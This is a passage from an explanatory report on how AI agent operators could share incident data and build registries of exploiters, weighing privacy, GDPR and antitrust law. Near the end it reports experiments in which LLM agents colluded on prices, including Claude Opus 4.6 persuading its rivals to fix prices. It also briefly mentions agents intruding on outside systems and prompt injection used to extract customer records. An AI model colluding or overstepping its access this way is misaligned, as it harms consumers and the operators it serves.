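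According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may use shared information only to make AI safer and more secure, for instance by testing their own models or creating training data to close a known safety gap. This restriction makes it less risky to tell a competitor about a weakness. The Forum plans to extend the arrangement to other leading AI companies.

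In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that copy their models. These competitors collect large numbers of answers from American models and use them to train their own, in breach of the American companies' terms of service. The three companies evidently see some commercial losses of their own as a reason to cooperate.

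Fear of antitrust law may limit how much AI developers share with rivals, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute. In July 2025, the US government proposed a national centre where AI companies could exchange warnings, but in February 2026 an official said there was no timetable for creating it.

### SAFE

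SAFE would involve many more organisations. The Open Secure AI Alliance published the draft on August 4, 2026. Nvidia had launched the alliance that July, and it had over 120 members a week later. Companies that deploy agents, their customers, cloud providers and independent researchers could all join SAFE. The organisers modelled it on NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation incidents. One Nvidia executive compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder, because it can monitor everything the agent does.

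Under the draft, members would keep the prompts, access permissions and records of the agent's actions from an incident. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend remedies. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says SAFE could also publish tests and detection rules for other organisations to reuse. If SAFE covered money pumps, an operator could download a test for the reseller's trick and run it on its own agent without waiting for the developer.

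Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) that the most valuable reports would be about near misses, which companies otherwise never publish. He also pointed out that many agent failures have no software patch and no fixed signature for a filter to match. Shared tests may therefore be more useful than the lists of addresses and file hashes that security companies usually exchange.

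The draft gives companies no special legal protection when they disclose an incident. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been little resistance and that companies wanted to share. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing loses its value quickly if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance when it published the draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive said it was unclear how much support the guidelines would get. In September 2026, the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source software projects, took over the alliance from Nvidia. SAFE was still a request for comments at that point, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026). Operators therefore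 did not yet have a service they could report to.

### Would anyone share a report about a bad trade?

None of these arrangements clearly covers commercial exploitation of agents. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement includes flaws that compromise a model's "intended functionality", and an agent that pays three fees to get its own room back isn't working as intended. But the Forum designed the agreement for serious risks to national security and public safety, and a $3 loss on a hotel booking is not that kind of risk. The April arrangement protects developers from companies that copy their models, but it doesn't protect operators when counterparties exploit their agents.

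SAFE comes closer because operators could join, but its draft mostly concerns agents that harm others. Members would report an agent that entered someone else's computer system without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live system after its operator suspected it lacked permission. An operator would have to report it if a seller used a prompt injection to make its agent hand over customer records, but not if the seller talked the agent into a bad price.

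Developers' own publications have a similar gap. The incidents that led to SAFE involved models that attacked outside systems during tests. Anthropic's reports on Claudius, its shopkeeping agent, do describe how customers exploited it, but they cover an experiment in the company's office, not a paying operator's losses.

The organisers could extend SAFE to bad trades with few changes to its design. A report would need the sequence of offers, what the agent held before and after, and how much it lost. The report could leave out the counterparty's name, since its purpose would be to correct the agent. To exclude ordinary bad bargains, the organisers could start with loops of trades that lose money and consider other kinds of exploitation once they had seen some examples.

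### Can operators leave defence to developers?

Developers are in the best position to find a flaw that many agents share, and only they can retrain the models they keep on their own servers. Small operators would also benefit without paying for their own investigators.

But a developer may not be allowed to look at the data from its deployments, because business customers' contracts often restrict how long it can keep their data and what it can use the data for. Even with full access, it sees only what passes through the model. The payment records that show a loss may be in the operator's accounting system, and the three swaps may be in three separate sessions that the developer has no reason to connect.

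The developer also has less reason than the operator to care about the loss. Suppose fixing the flaw the reseller exploits would cost the developer $50,000. The reseller takes $182,500 a year from the developer's customers, so the fix would be well worth $50,000 to them as a group. But the developer recovers that money only if the fix prevents it from losing enough business, and customers won't leave over a loss they haven't noticed.

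Agents built on open models, which anyone can download and run, may have no developer watching them. If an operator runs such a model on its own computers, the developer receives no logs and can't change the copy. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the operator has to install it. Another company may have modified the model before the operator downloaded it, so it may be unclear who introduced a flaw.

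MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes FLARE-AI, a working demonstration of a system that helps researchers report AI flaws to someone who can fix them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* recommends that developers set up programmes to receive these reports, coordinate when a flaw affects many models, and give outside testers legal protection. These measures would help an operator that had found a money pump, but someone would still have to be responsible for maintaining the model.

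Some large operators can look for problems themselves. According to SiliconANGLE, Uber has a system that reconstructs what its agents did and why in more than 200,000 sessions a day. Uber built it to detect security threats, but a similar system connected to payment records could also look for loops of trades. An operator with only a few dozen bookings a month would have too little data to find a pattern. It could still send its developer the three bookings and the missing $3, and the developer could check whether other customers' agents had lost money in the same way.

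## What does a shared registry reveal, and to whom?

An operator that reports the three bookings and the missing $3 to its developer also reveals where a traveller planned to stay, on which nights and at what price. A shared registry would collect thousands of such reports, which could expose the people whose agents lost money. Queries to the registry could expose whom an operator is about to deal with, and other exploiters could learn from descriptions of successful tricks which agents are vulnerable to them.

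### Reports and queries

A report can identify a traveller without naming them. The hotel reseller can match a complaint about a loop of swaps at 10:02 on May 14 to the customer in its own records, and it could retaliate by cancelling the booking. A company's reports may also show its rivals which suppliers it uses and what it pays them.

Public registries reveal more. Xiong and colleagues explain that under ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for agent registries, the ledger holds short ratings and fuller evidence is stored in files elsewhere. But even a short rating links the reviewer's account to the agent it dealt with. Anyone could also use Xiong and colleagues' method for finding Sybils to identify which accounts belong to one honest customer.

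An operator's queries reveal its plans, because it normally checks a counterparty just before trading. If a manufacturer's agent looks up five lithium suppliers in one afternoon, whoever runs the registry can guess that the manufacturer is about to buy lithium, and could sell that information to someone who would raise the price. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five systems that help agents find one another. Some offer no privacy option, while one has a separate private path for lookups.

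Hidden queries would make it hard to enforce the law merchant's rule that only traders who checked first can complain, because the judge has to know who checked. The blind signatures described earlier could help by letting the registry sign a receipt for each query without seeing the counterparty's name. The operator would show the receipt only if it later complained.

### Lists of victims

Fraudsters already keep registries of their victims. They record which scam worked on each person and how much that person lost, then share or sell the lists, according to Westpac's *Scammed twice* (2025). A buyer who knows these details can pose convincingly as the police or a recovery service. Jen Shah, a reality television star convicted over a telemarketing scam, made extra money by selling lists of her victims, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

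These lists are valuable because many victims pay again. *Using scammers' data to estimate the impact and importance* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2024) studied the records of four mail-fraud businesses that operated over nearly 20 years. It found that 62% of victims responded to more than one letter, and that a small percentage accounted for most of the losses. According to ConsumerAffairs, no reliable national figures exist on how often scammers target people a second time.

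A registry entry that names an operator, its model and the trick that worked on it contains much the same information as a list of scam victims. An agent without memory is a better target than a person, because it doesn't grow suspicious after the first loss. An entry that names only the model still points exploiters to every operator that uses it. But an operator can fix its agent, which makes the entry useless to exploiters, whereas a person may stay vulnerable for years.

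### When should a registry publish a trick?

Security researchers face a similar problem when they find a flaw in software. They usually tell the software's maker privately, give it time to release a fix, and then publish the details. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, gave makers a reason to hurry by setting a standard deadline of 90 days, or seven days for flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

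The hotel reseller already knows its own trick, so keeping the trick secret only holds back copycats. Suppose that after publication, a share u of the vulnerable agents remains uncorrected and c copycats appear, each as active as the reseller. Total losses are then u(1 + c) times their previous level. If 40% of agents remain uncorrected, losses would be 80% of that level with one copycat and 120% with two. The registry should therefore tell developers first and publish the trick once they have corrected most of the agents.

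Attackers would probably target uncorrected agents more than before. *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025) describes how British fraudsters move to smaller banks and payment firms with weaker controls when one bank improves its defences. Small operators that are slow to install corrections could suffer in the same way. The registry can at least leave victims' names out of its descriptions, since nobody needs them to recognise the trick.

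### Looking up part of a hash

Services that collect leaked passwords let people check whether theirs is among them without sending the password. They compare hashes, which threat feeds also use to identify files. *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials* (Li, Pal and colleagues, 2019) describes how one such service, Have I Been Pwned, works. The user's program hashes the password and sends only the first 20 bits of the hash, which have about a million possible values. The service returns every hash on its list that begins with those bits, and the program looks for a full match on the user's computer. With 501 million passwords on the list, each answer contains about 480 hashes on average.

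An operator could look up a reseller in the same way, but a 20-bit prefix might reveal too much. If the operator might plausibly deal with any of 200,000 booking firms, there is an 83% chance that no other firm shares the reseller's prefix, so the registry could usually tell which firm the operator was checking. An 8-bit prefix has 256 possible values, so about 780 firms would share each one. If the registry listed 10,000 exploiters, each answer would contain about 39 entries, which is still very little data. Several lookups together could still reveal which firms the operator was checking, because only some combinations of firms are plausible.

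Li and colleagues found that the prefix can seriously weaken password security. In simulations, an attacker who knew the username and the 20-bit prefix could guess 71% of passwords within 1,000 attempts, even for people with no previously leaked password, which was 12 times the success rate without the prefix.

One remedy for services that check usernames and passwords together is to calculate the prefix from the username alone, so that it reveals nothing about the password. Similarly, an operator could request all the registry's entries for one marketplace and then do its own search for the seller. The registry would learn which marketplace the operator was using but not which seller it was checking.

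### Why hashing protects so little

Replacing account numbers with hashes does not make a registry's records anonymous if the numbers are short. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and a modern graphics card can calculate billions of simple hashes a second, so anyone with the hashed list could hash every possible number in under a second and see which ones match. A slow hash that took a tenth of a second to calculate would increase the time to 116 days on one processor, but 1,000 processors could finish in under three hours.

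Longer identifiers can be easy to guess too. Public company registers list business names to try. Cryptocurrency wallet addresses are long and look random, but the blockchain lists every address that has made a payment. Mixing a secret key into the hash keeps outsiders from testing their guesses, but whoever holds the key can still test them.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. Suppose operators A and B want to know which resellers have cheated both of them. They agree on a way to turn each reseller's name into a number. A's resellers become 2 and 3, and B's become 3 and 5. A chooses a secret power, 3, and B chooses another, 5. After every calculation, they keep only the remainder from dividing by 23.

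1. A raises its numbers to the power of 3 and sends B the results, 8 and 4.
2. B raises those to the power of 5 and returns 16 and 12, in the same order.
3. B raises its own numbers to the power of 5 and sends A the results, 13 and 20.
4. A raises those to the power of 3 and gets 12 and 19.

The number 12 appears in both sets of results, so A knows that its second reseller, number 3, is also on B's list. This works because raising a number to the power of 3 and then 5 gives the same result as raising it to the power of 5 and then 3. With numbers this small, A could find B's secret power by trial and error, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long or an equivalent method.

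Each operator still learns how long the other's list is. A dishonest operator can learn much more by adding names it is merely curious about. If A put all 200,000 booking firms on its list, it would discover every booking firm on B's. The operators could prevent this by limiting list length or requiring evidence for each entry.

Li and colleagues rejected the basic form of this method for checking passwords because the service would have to send each user a list of around a billion entries. It would be practical for a registry of 10,000 exploiters, since at 32 bytes per entry the protected list would take up 320 kilobytes, which operators could easily download every morning. Each lookup would then need only one short exchange, which would reveal to the registry that the operator had checked somebody, but not whom.

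### Training a model together

Firms can also use federated learning to train a fraud detector together without pooling their records. Suppose three operators, A, B and C, share a model that estimates how suspicious a series of bookings is. One of its settings, initially 0.5, is the weight it gives to a booking that ends in the original room. Each operator trains the model on its own records, and the weight becomes 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. A coordinator averages these, counting C twice because it has twice as many bookings as either of the others, and sends everyone the result, 0.55. They repeat the process until the model stops improving.

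Swift, the network that banks use to send one another payment instructions, tested this approach in 2025. The joint model, trained on ten million artificial transactions, was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Fintech News Singapore reports that 13 financial institutions took part and that Swift planned to include more in a second phase. As with Project Aurora, banks may get worse results with real transactions. Known frauds are also easier to find than a money pump that nobody has noticed.

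Some evidence comes from real banks, though it concerns sharing fraud information in general, not joint training. *Sharing Fraud Intelligence under the Payment Services Regulation* (Arnal, 2026) reports that CaixaBank, Santander and BBVA launched a service called FrauDfense Check in June 2026, after a pilot showed it could detect fraud worth millions of euros. That figure doesn't show how much of the fraud the banks would have caught by themselves.

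Joint training still leaks some information. When A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the coordinator can guess that A has seen many loops. Researchers have reconstructed individual training examples from such changes in larger models. The operators can hide their separate contributions by adding secret numbers that cancel out when the contributions are combined.

This trick would also let them count the reseller's loops without revealing who had lost money. Suppose A, B and C found 1, 0 and 2 loops. A and B secretly agree on the number 40, B and C on 15, and A and C on 8. The first operator in each pair adds the number to its count, and the second subtracts it. A sends the coordinator 1 + 40 + 8 = 49, B sends 0 − 40 + 15 = −25, and C sends 2 − 15 − 8 = −21. The coordinator adds these up and gets the correct total, 3, but can't tell who found the loops. If A and B shared their counts, they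 could still work out C's by subtracting them from the total. Hiding the separate counts also makes it harder to catch an operator that invents loops.

### When is a record about an agent personal data?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information about a person who has been identified or could be. The Council of the EU (2026) restates this definition in a proposal to simplify the EU's digital rules. An agent has no data protection rights. If a large company runs the hotel reseller, a record of its agent's trades normally isn't personal data. If one person runs the reseller from home, the same record is personal data, even if it identifies them only by an account number that a bank could link to them. A report that includes a traveller's booking is also personal data about the traveller.

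Replacing names with codes (pseudonymisation) reduces the risk to these people but doesn't automatically exempt the records from the law. In June 2026, EU governments were still negotiating how the rules should apply when one organisation passes such records to another (Council of the EU, 2026).

A registry needs a lawful ground for holding personal data. It can hardly rely on consent, since exploiters would refuse, so "legitimate interests" is a better choice. According to JD Supra's *GDPR*, someone must have a legitimate interest, they must need the data to pursue it, and the interests or rights of the people in the records must not outweigh it. The GDPR itself mentions preventing fraud as a legitimate interest. But the processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation should specify which type of fraud it wants to prevent and what data it needs, according to the law firm A&O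 Shearman's summary of draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

The EDPB (2024) also advises organisations to consider whether less intrusive means could achieve the same purpose. A registry's operator might therefore struggle to justify sending every member a readable list of names if the registry could answer queries through private set intersection.

The hotel reseller keeps its promises, so it may not count as a fraudster. A registry could claim a legitimate interest in preventing ordinary commercial losses, but that would be a weaker reason for recording someone's name. If the registry does accuse people of crimes, the GDPR allows it to process that data only under official control or where a law authorises it.

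### What new EU rules permit

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation would give payment firms much clearer permission to share fraud data. Under the text agreed by the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament, firms must exchange it when they have objectively justified reasons to suspect a user of fraud. They can share account, transaction and device details and the reasons for their suspicion, but not how a customer typically behaves when logging in. They must assess the privacy risks together before they start sharing, and delete what they receive within five years of the suspected fraud. They must assess another firm's report before closing an account solely because of it.

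Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that the Council adopted the regulation by 27 votes to none in October 2026. A parliamentary committee approved it on December 1, and Parliament has scheduled the final vote for December 14. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) explains that the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force. Payment firms will therefore probably have to start sharing in late 2028.

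These rules cover payment firms, not agent operators. A payment firm could report a suspicious reseller on an operator's behalf, but the regulation limits which data it can share. Arnal warns that new signs of fraud may not fit the permitted categories. The offers that led an agent around a loop of swaps could easily be an example.

Arnal also describes a circular problem in which payment firms and online platforms can exchange data once they suspect fraud, but each may need the other's data to become suspicious. In the reseller's case, the payment firm would see only some small payments, while the marketplace would see only bookings that customers had agreed to change.

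From July 10, 2027, separate anti-money-laundering rules will let banks and other covered firms form partnerships to share information with one another and with authorities. The EDPB and the EU's anti-money-laundering authority are preparing joint guidelines on this sharing. *Exchange of information in the framework of partnerships for information sharing* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the EU, allows the partnerships to be national or cross-border. But members generally can't pass what they learn to outsiders, according to the consultancy Projective Group, so a separate registry for agents could not simply copy the partnerships' records.

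### Checking a report without exposing anyone

Evidence detailed enough to check a report can also expose someone. If a reseller sells 100 laps a day, a complaint that gives the exact minute points to one customer. A complaint that gives only the day could have come from any of 100 customers, and one that gives only the month of May could have come from any of 3,100. But with only the month, an honest reseller accused of cheating can't find the booking and explain what happened.

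A trusted intermediary can ease this problem by collecting the full evidence and telling members only what they need to know. Arnal gives the example of EuroDaT, an independent data trustee that lets banks compare information in a secure environment before they have grounds for suspicion. The French central bank's fraud registry shares suspicious account identifiers but not the holders' names. But an intermediary that sees everything is an attractive target for hackers, and it could misuse the data itself, like the law merchant's dishonest judge.

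The operator could also keep its evidence sealed unless somebody disputes the report. It would combine its three booking records with a long random number, calculate a hash of the result, and file the hash with a short complaint, such as "loop of swaps in May, loss under $5". The random number stops others from guessing the records. If the reseller objects, the operator shows the records and the random number to an arbitrator, who recalculates the hash. A match proves that the operator hasn't changed its evidence since filing, but not that the evidence was genuine, so the arbitrator would also have to ask the payment firm.

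*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that contracts between organisations name arbitrators and set standards of evidence in advance, though it cautions that disputes will be resolved only at human speed. It also recommends letting agents prove a claim without revealing the details behind it. For example, an agent could prove that it has sufficient funds without showing its balance. The payment firm could likewise certify that an operator had paid the reseller in May without revealing the exact date or the amount.

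Nobody would pay an arbitrator to examine a $3 loss, but a registry could wait until it had 20 complaints about one reseller and have an arbitrator open three at random. If half the complaints were false, the arbitrator would have an 89% chance of finding at least one false one. Only the arbitrator would see the three records, and the other 17 customers would not have to reveal theirs to anyone.

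## When does sharing information about counterparties become collusion?

Registry members are often competitors, and antitrust law limits what competitors may tell one another and do together. Sharing a complaint can therefore be illegal even if an arbitrator has confirmed that it is true.

### High prices and joint refusals

Competitors who know one another's prices can keep them high without agreeing to do so. Suppose two hotels each have 10 guests a night paying $200, and each room costs $100 to provide, so each hotel earns $1,000 a night. One hotel's agent quietly starts offering $180 and wins five of the other's guests. That hotel then earns $80 on each of 15 guests, or $1,200 a night. When the other hotel finds out and matches the price, each goes back to 10 guests and earns $800 a night. Suppose both hotels charge $180 for 20 nights before returning to $200.

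The first hotel gains $200 for each night its discount stays secret, then loses $4,000 in total, so the discount is worth offering only if it stays secret for more than 20 nights. If a shared record reveals it after one night, the hotel loses $3,800 overall, so it has no reason to offer the discount and guests keep paying $200. The fast reporting that helps members catch exploiters also protects high prices in this case.

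Competitors can also drive someone out of business by all refusing to deal with them, which American courts call a group boycott or a joint refusal to deal. This is why a blacklist works against exploiters, but it would work just as well against a booking site that had done nothing more than undercut the hotels.

### Two entries about a customer

Suppose the hotels' agents share a registry of troublesome customers. One entry reads "took delivery and never paid", and another reads "rejected three offers and got a discount". Both entries may be true, and both describe customers who cost a hotel money.

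A hotel that refuses the first customer saves money even if every other hotel accepts them. But refusing the second customer the $20 discount is better only if the chance of losing them is below 20%. The hotel earns $80 if its agent gives the discount. If the agent refuses, the hotel earns $100 if the customer stays and nothing if they leave.

That chance depends on what the other hotels do. Suppose it is 50% when they all give discounts, and falls in proportion as fewer do. Refusing then becomes worthwhile once fewer than 40% of the other hotels would give this customer a discount. So if a little over 60% of the agents start refusing, the rest will earn more by doing the same.

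Nobody has to plan this, because many of the agents may run on the same model, and that model may treat any entry in a registry of troublesome customers as a warning. Operators that adjust their agents according to results would then find that refusing concessions is more profitable. Customers would gain nothing by bargaining hard, even though hard bargaining helps keep prices down.

Customers talked Claudius, Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, into discounts, and a registry could easily treat them all as wrongdoers. An entry could record that a customer lied by inventing a discount code, but a customer who just asks for a discount has done nothing wrong, even if the agent was foolish to agree.

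### What the courts have allowed

In *Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association v. United States* (1914), American lumber retailers had circulated lists of wholesalers, which were listed only because they competed with the retailers by selling directly to consumers. The lists didn't tell anyone to stop buying from these wholesalers, but the Supreme Court held that their natural effect was to make retailers stop, and that circulating them was an illegal conspiracy. Any retailer acting alone could lawfully have stopped buying from a wholesaler.

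*Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925) concerned a trick much closer to the hotel reseller's. Manufacturers promised builders cement for a particular job at a fixed price, but in practice builders didn't have to take it. Some builders signed contracts for the same job with several manufacturers, each of which saw only an ordinary order. Suppose a builder needed 1,000 barrels and ordered that amount from each of three manufacturers at $2 a barrel. If the price rose to $2.50, the builder could take all 3,000 barrels and make $1,000 on the 2,000 it didn't need. If the price fell, it could cancel and buy elsewhere.

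The manufacturers reported these contracts to their association, which sent people to check how much cement each job needed. They also exchanged lists of customers with overdue debts. The Supreme Court allowed this because the information helped members prevent fraud and each remained free to act on it or not. The government hadn't shown that they agreed on how to use the debtor lists or whom to refuse credit.

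*United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969) shows why mentioning a discount in a shared record about a counterparty can be legally risky. Makers of cardboard boxes had told one another, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. They had no agreement to stick to those prices, and the exchanges were irregular. The Supreme Court still found an antitrust violation, because a few companies dominated the market and the exchanges tended to stabilise prices.

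In *Burtch v. Milberg Factors* (2011), the bankruptcy trustee for Factory 2-U, a clothing retailer, sued a group of factors, which are finance companies that take on the risk that a supplier's customers won't pay. The factors had discussed Factory 2-U's credit before it went bankrupt, and the trustee claimed that they had jointly cut off its credit. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because sharing credit information wasn't illegal by itself and the complaint didn't plausibly show an agreement. The factors had made different decisions at different times, some declining orders while others approved them.

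American courts also ask whether a company did something that would have made sense only if its competitors did the same. Refusing a customer who never pays makes sense whatever competitors do, but a joint refusal to give discounts makes sense for each company only if the others take part.

The European Union's Court of Justice set out more explicit conditions in *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), a case about a Spanish register of borrowers' debts. It held that such a register doesn't normally restrict competition if

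- the market isn't highly concentrated
- the register doesn't reveal which lender supplied the information
- all lenders can use it on equal terms, in law and in practice

The Court left it to the Spanish courts to decide whether this register met the conditions. It also thought that registers could help competition by letting a new lender with no records of its own judge borrowers more accurately. The first condition may be the hardest for agents to meet, because even if thousands of operators belonged to a registry, most of their agents could run on models from three or four developers.

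### RealPage

In August 2024, the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to American landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private, up-to-date details of their rents and leases, and that it used these to recommend what each of them should charge. Under the alleged arrangement, competitors' data could influence a landlord's rents without the landlord ever seeing it.

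Under a settlement proposed by the US Justice Department and RealPage in November 2025, RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' private data when it calculates a rent. RealPage can still train its models on such data if it is at least 12 months old, but the models can't use it to estimate effects for areas smaller than a state. The company must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It admitted no wrongdoing and pays no fine.

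The RealPage settlement doesn't set a legal precedent, but the case shows that sharing information through an independent company doesn't make it safe. RealPage wasn't a landlord, and the alleged harm came from the data it collected and the advice it gave. A registry that advised hotels to refuse a customer's request for a discount would be doing something similar.

California has since banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, effective January 2026. The law also covers software that influences commercial terms other than price, so advice that leaves out the dollar amount might still fall under it.

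### What the agencies said about cyber threats

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, said that the law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that descriptions of cyber attacks are usually technical and very different from current prices or business plans.

*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that some experts think the same guidance could cover cooperation on AI safety. But Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that a statement about what federal agencies intend to enforce doesn't protect companies from private lawsuits or state-law claims. That is why Congress added an exemption in the 2015 Act.

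The agencies made the general position less certain in late 2024, when they withdrew their broader 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They have asked for comments on a replacement but haven't yet issued guidance on AI security, according to Just Security. Companies can ask for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months.

This uncertainty affects what developers discuss. Chris Meserole, who leads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had talked cautiously about how to identify distillation (training a model on a competitor's answers) but had not discussed how to counter it because of antitrust concerns. These companies evidently see more risk in agreeing on a response than in sharing information.

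### A proposed exemption

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced on July 23, would exempt some cooperation on AI from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information or help one another in good faith to deal with any of six kinds of risk:

- hostile states stealing, copying or misusing AI
- AI that helps to develop weapons
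- AI that disrupts critical infrastructure
- people losing the ability to oversee or control AI
- AI that improves itself in ways that create one of these dangers
- unauthorised access that creates one of these dangers or benefits a hostile state

Companies could also agree to delay or limit an AI system in order to reduce these risks, if they notified the Justice Department first.

A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. It would also need internal controls to limit other uses of the information it received. The government could still seek a court order to stop cooperation that was likely to increase the risks overall.

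The bill would give very little protection to a registry of exploiters. The hotel reseller doesn't threaten national security or take control of anyone's agent. A prompt injection attack might count if it seriously weakened an operator's control, but even then the protection for sharing information would exclude "boycotting, or exchanges of price or cost information". A joint blacklist could easily look like a boycott, and the evidence of a money pump consists largely of prices.

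An article in Just Security argues that these limits make abuse highly unlikely. Its writers had developed an earlier proposal of this kind, and their institute advised the bill's sponsors.

### The lawsuit over the pace of AI

The debate became much more heated in September, when leading developers discussed slowing down. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate to slow development. He suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably the same day. Altman added that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption.

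Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes the subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The court had not approved the lawsuit as a class action by October 3 (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

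The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, concerns the pace of AI development, not registries, and a ruling against the companies wouldn't make it illegal to report a customer who never paid. But the plaintiffs object only to the companies agreeing to slow down, not to each company deciding to do so separately, which is the same distinction the court made in *Burtch*. If public replies to an essay turn out to be enough evidence of an agreement, members of a registry would be unwise to announce how they will treat the parties it lists.

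### The administration's objection

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for an antitrust exemption and new regulations at the same time. In his personal opinion, the regulations would keep out new competitors and the exemption would make this worse (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Attorney general Todd Blanche declined to prejudge the question. The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

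That objection was to a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The administration has been friendlier to sharing information about threats, and promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation. The bill combines the two, which may make the less controversial information-sharing part harder to pass. Senators also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

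Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller competitor, called the large AI developers' request "a cartel by another name" because it would let them set the rules for everyone else.

Many lawyers think an exemption is unnecessary. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of antitrust experts on coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another cited a Supreme Court case involving professional engineers, which arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Registry operators therefore can't assume that good intentions will protect them.

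### Designing a safer registry

A registry should begin by limiting itself to facts about misconduct. The test from the hotel example helps to separate these from complaints about competition:

| Entry | Is it worth refusing this party if no competitor does? | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Took delivery and never paid | Yes | Include |
| Sent an agent hidden instructions | Yes | Include |
| Sold a loop of swaps that left the agent with a loss | Yes | Include, without prices |
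| Rejected three offers and got a discount | Usually not | Leave out |
| Sells rooms for less than other booking sites | No | Leave out |

Of all the entries, the loop of swaps has the least certain case for inclusion. The Supreme Court allowed the cement manufacturers to share information that prevented fraud, but the reseller keeps its promises, so its trades may not be fraud. The entry would be easier to defend if it described the trades accurately without calling them fraud.

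It should also leave out the prices. A short complaint backed by sealed records, as described earlier, would keep them from competitors.

An independent organisation should keep the registry and hide which member filed each report. It should pass on facts and let each member decide how to respond. Even a reputation score could cause trouble if it came with a recommended cut-off. If a developer set every customer's agent to refuse anyone scoring below 0.5, thousands of competing operators would refuse the same parties without having decided to.

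Each operator should therefore choose its own rule for when to refuse a listed party and record its reasons. Under the earlier formula, operators have good reasons to choose different rules because they stand to gain and lose different amounts.

This makes a registry less effective, because an exploiter can keep trading with any operator that accepts it. But members don't need an agreement to avoid someone who never pays. If the evidence is good, most will independently refuse to trade with the exploiter for the same reason.

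Finally, any operator that meets reasonable standards should be able to join on equal terms. A registry that only large companies could use would leave their smaller competitors exposed to exploiters. The credit bureaus' rule that members must contribute data would need an exception for new operators that have no data yet.

### Can agents collude using harmless data?

Leaving prices out of what agents share may not prevent collusion, because capable agents can coordinate using very little information. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested this by having two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over hundreds of rounds. Each agent could see past prices and its own results, but couldn't message the other. Nobody told the agents to collude, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level. Their notes suggested they were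 partly trying to avoid a price war. When the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

Later experiments let agents talk to one another. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) found that AI sellers were more inclined to collude when they could exchange messages, though this varied between models. In February 2026, Andon Labs, which had helped run Anthropic's shop, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its competitors to fix prices in a simulation where models ran competing vending machines. Andon had told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so the result shows what an agent can do under pressure, but not how often ordinary agents would do it.

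None of these experiments included a registry of misconduct. The agents saw prices or exchanged messages, and a well-designed registry would allow neither. The evidence is therefore stronger for the general danger of collusion than for the claim that reports of unpaid bills would raise prices.

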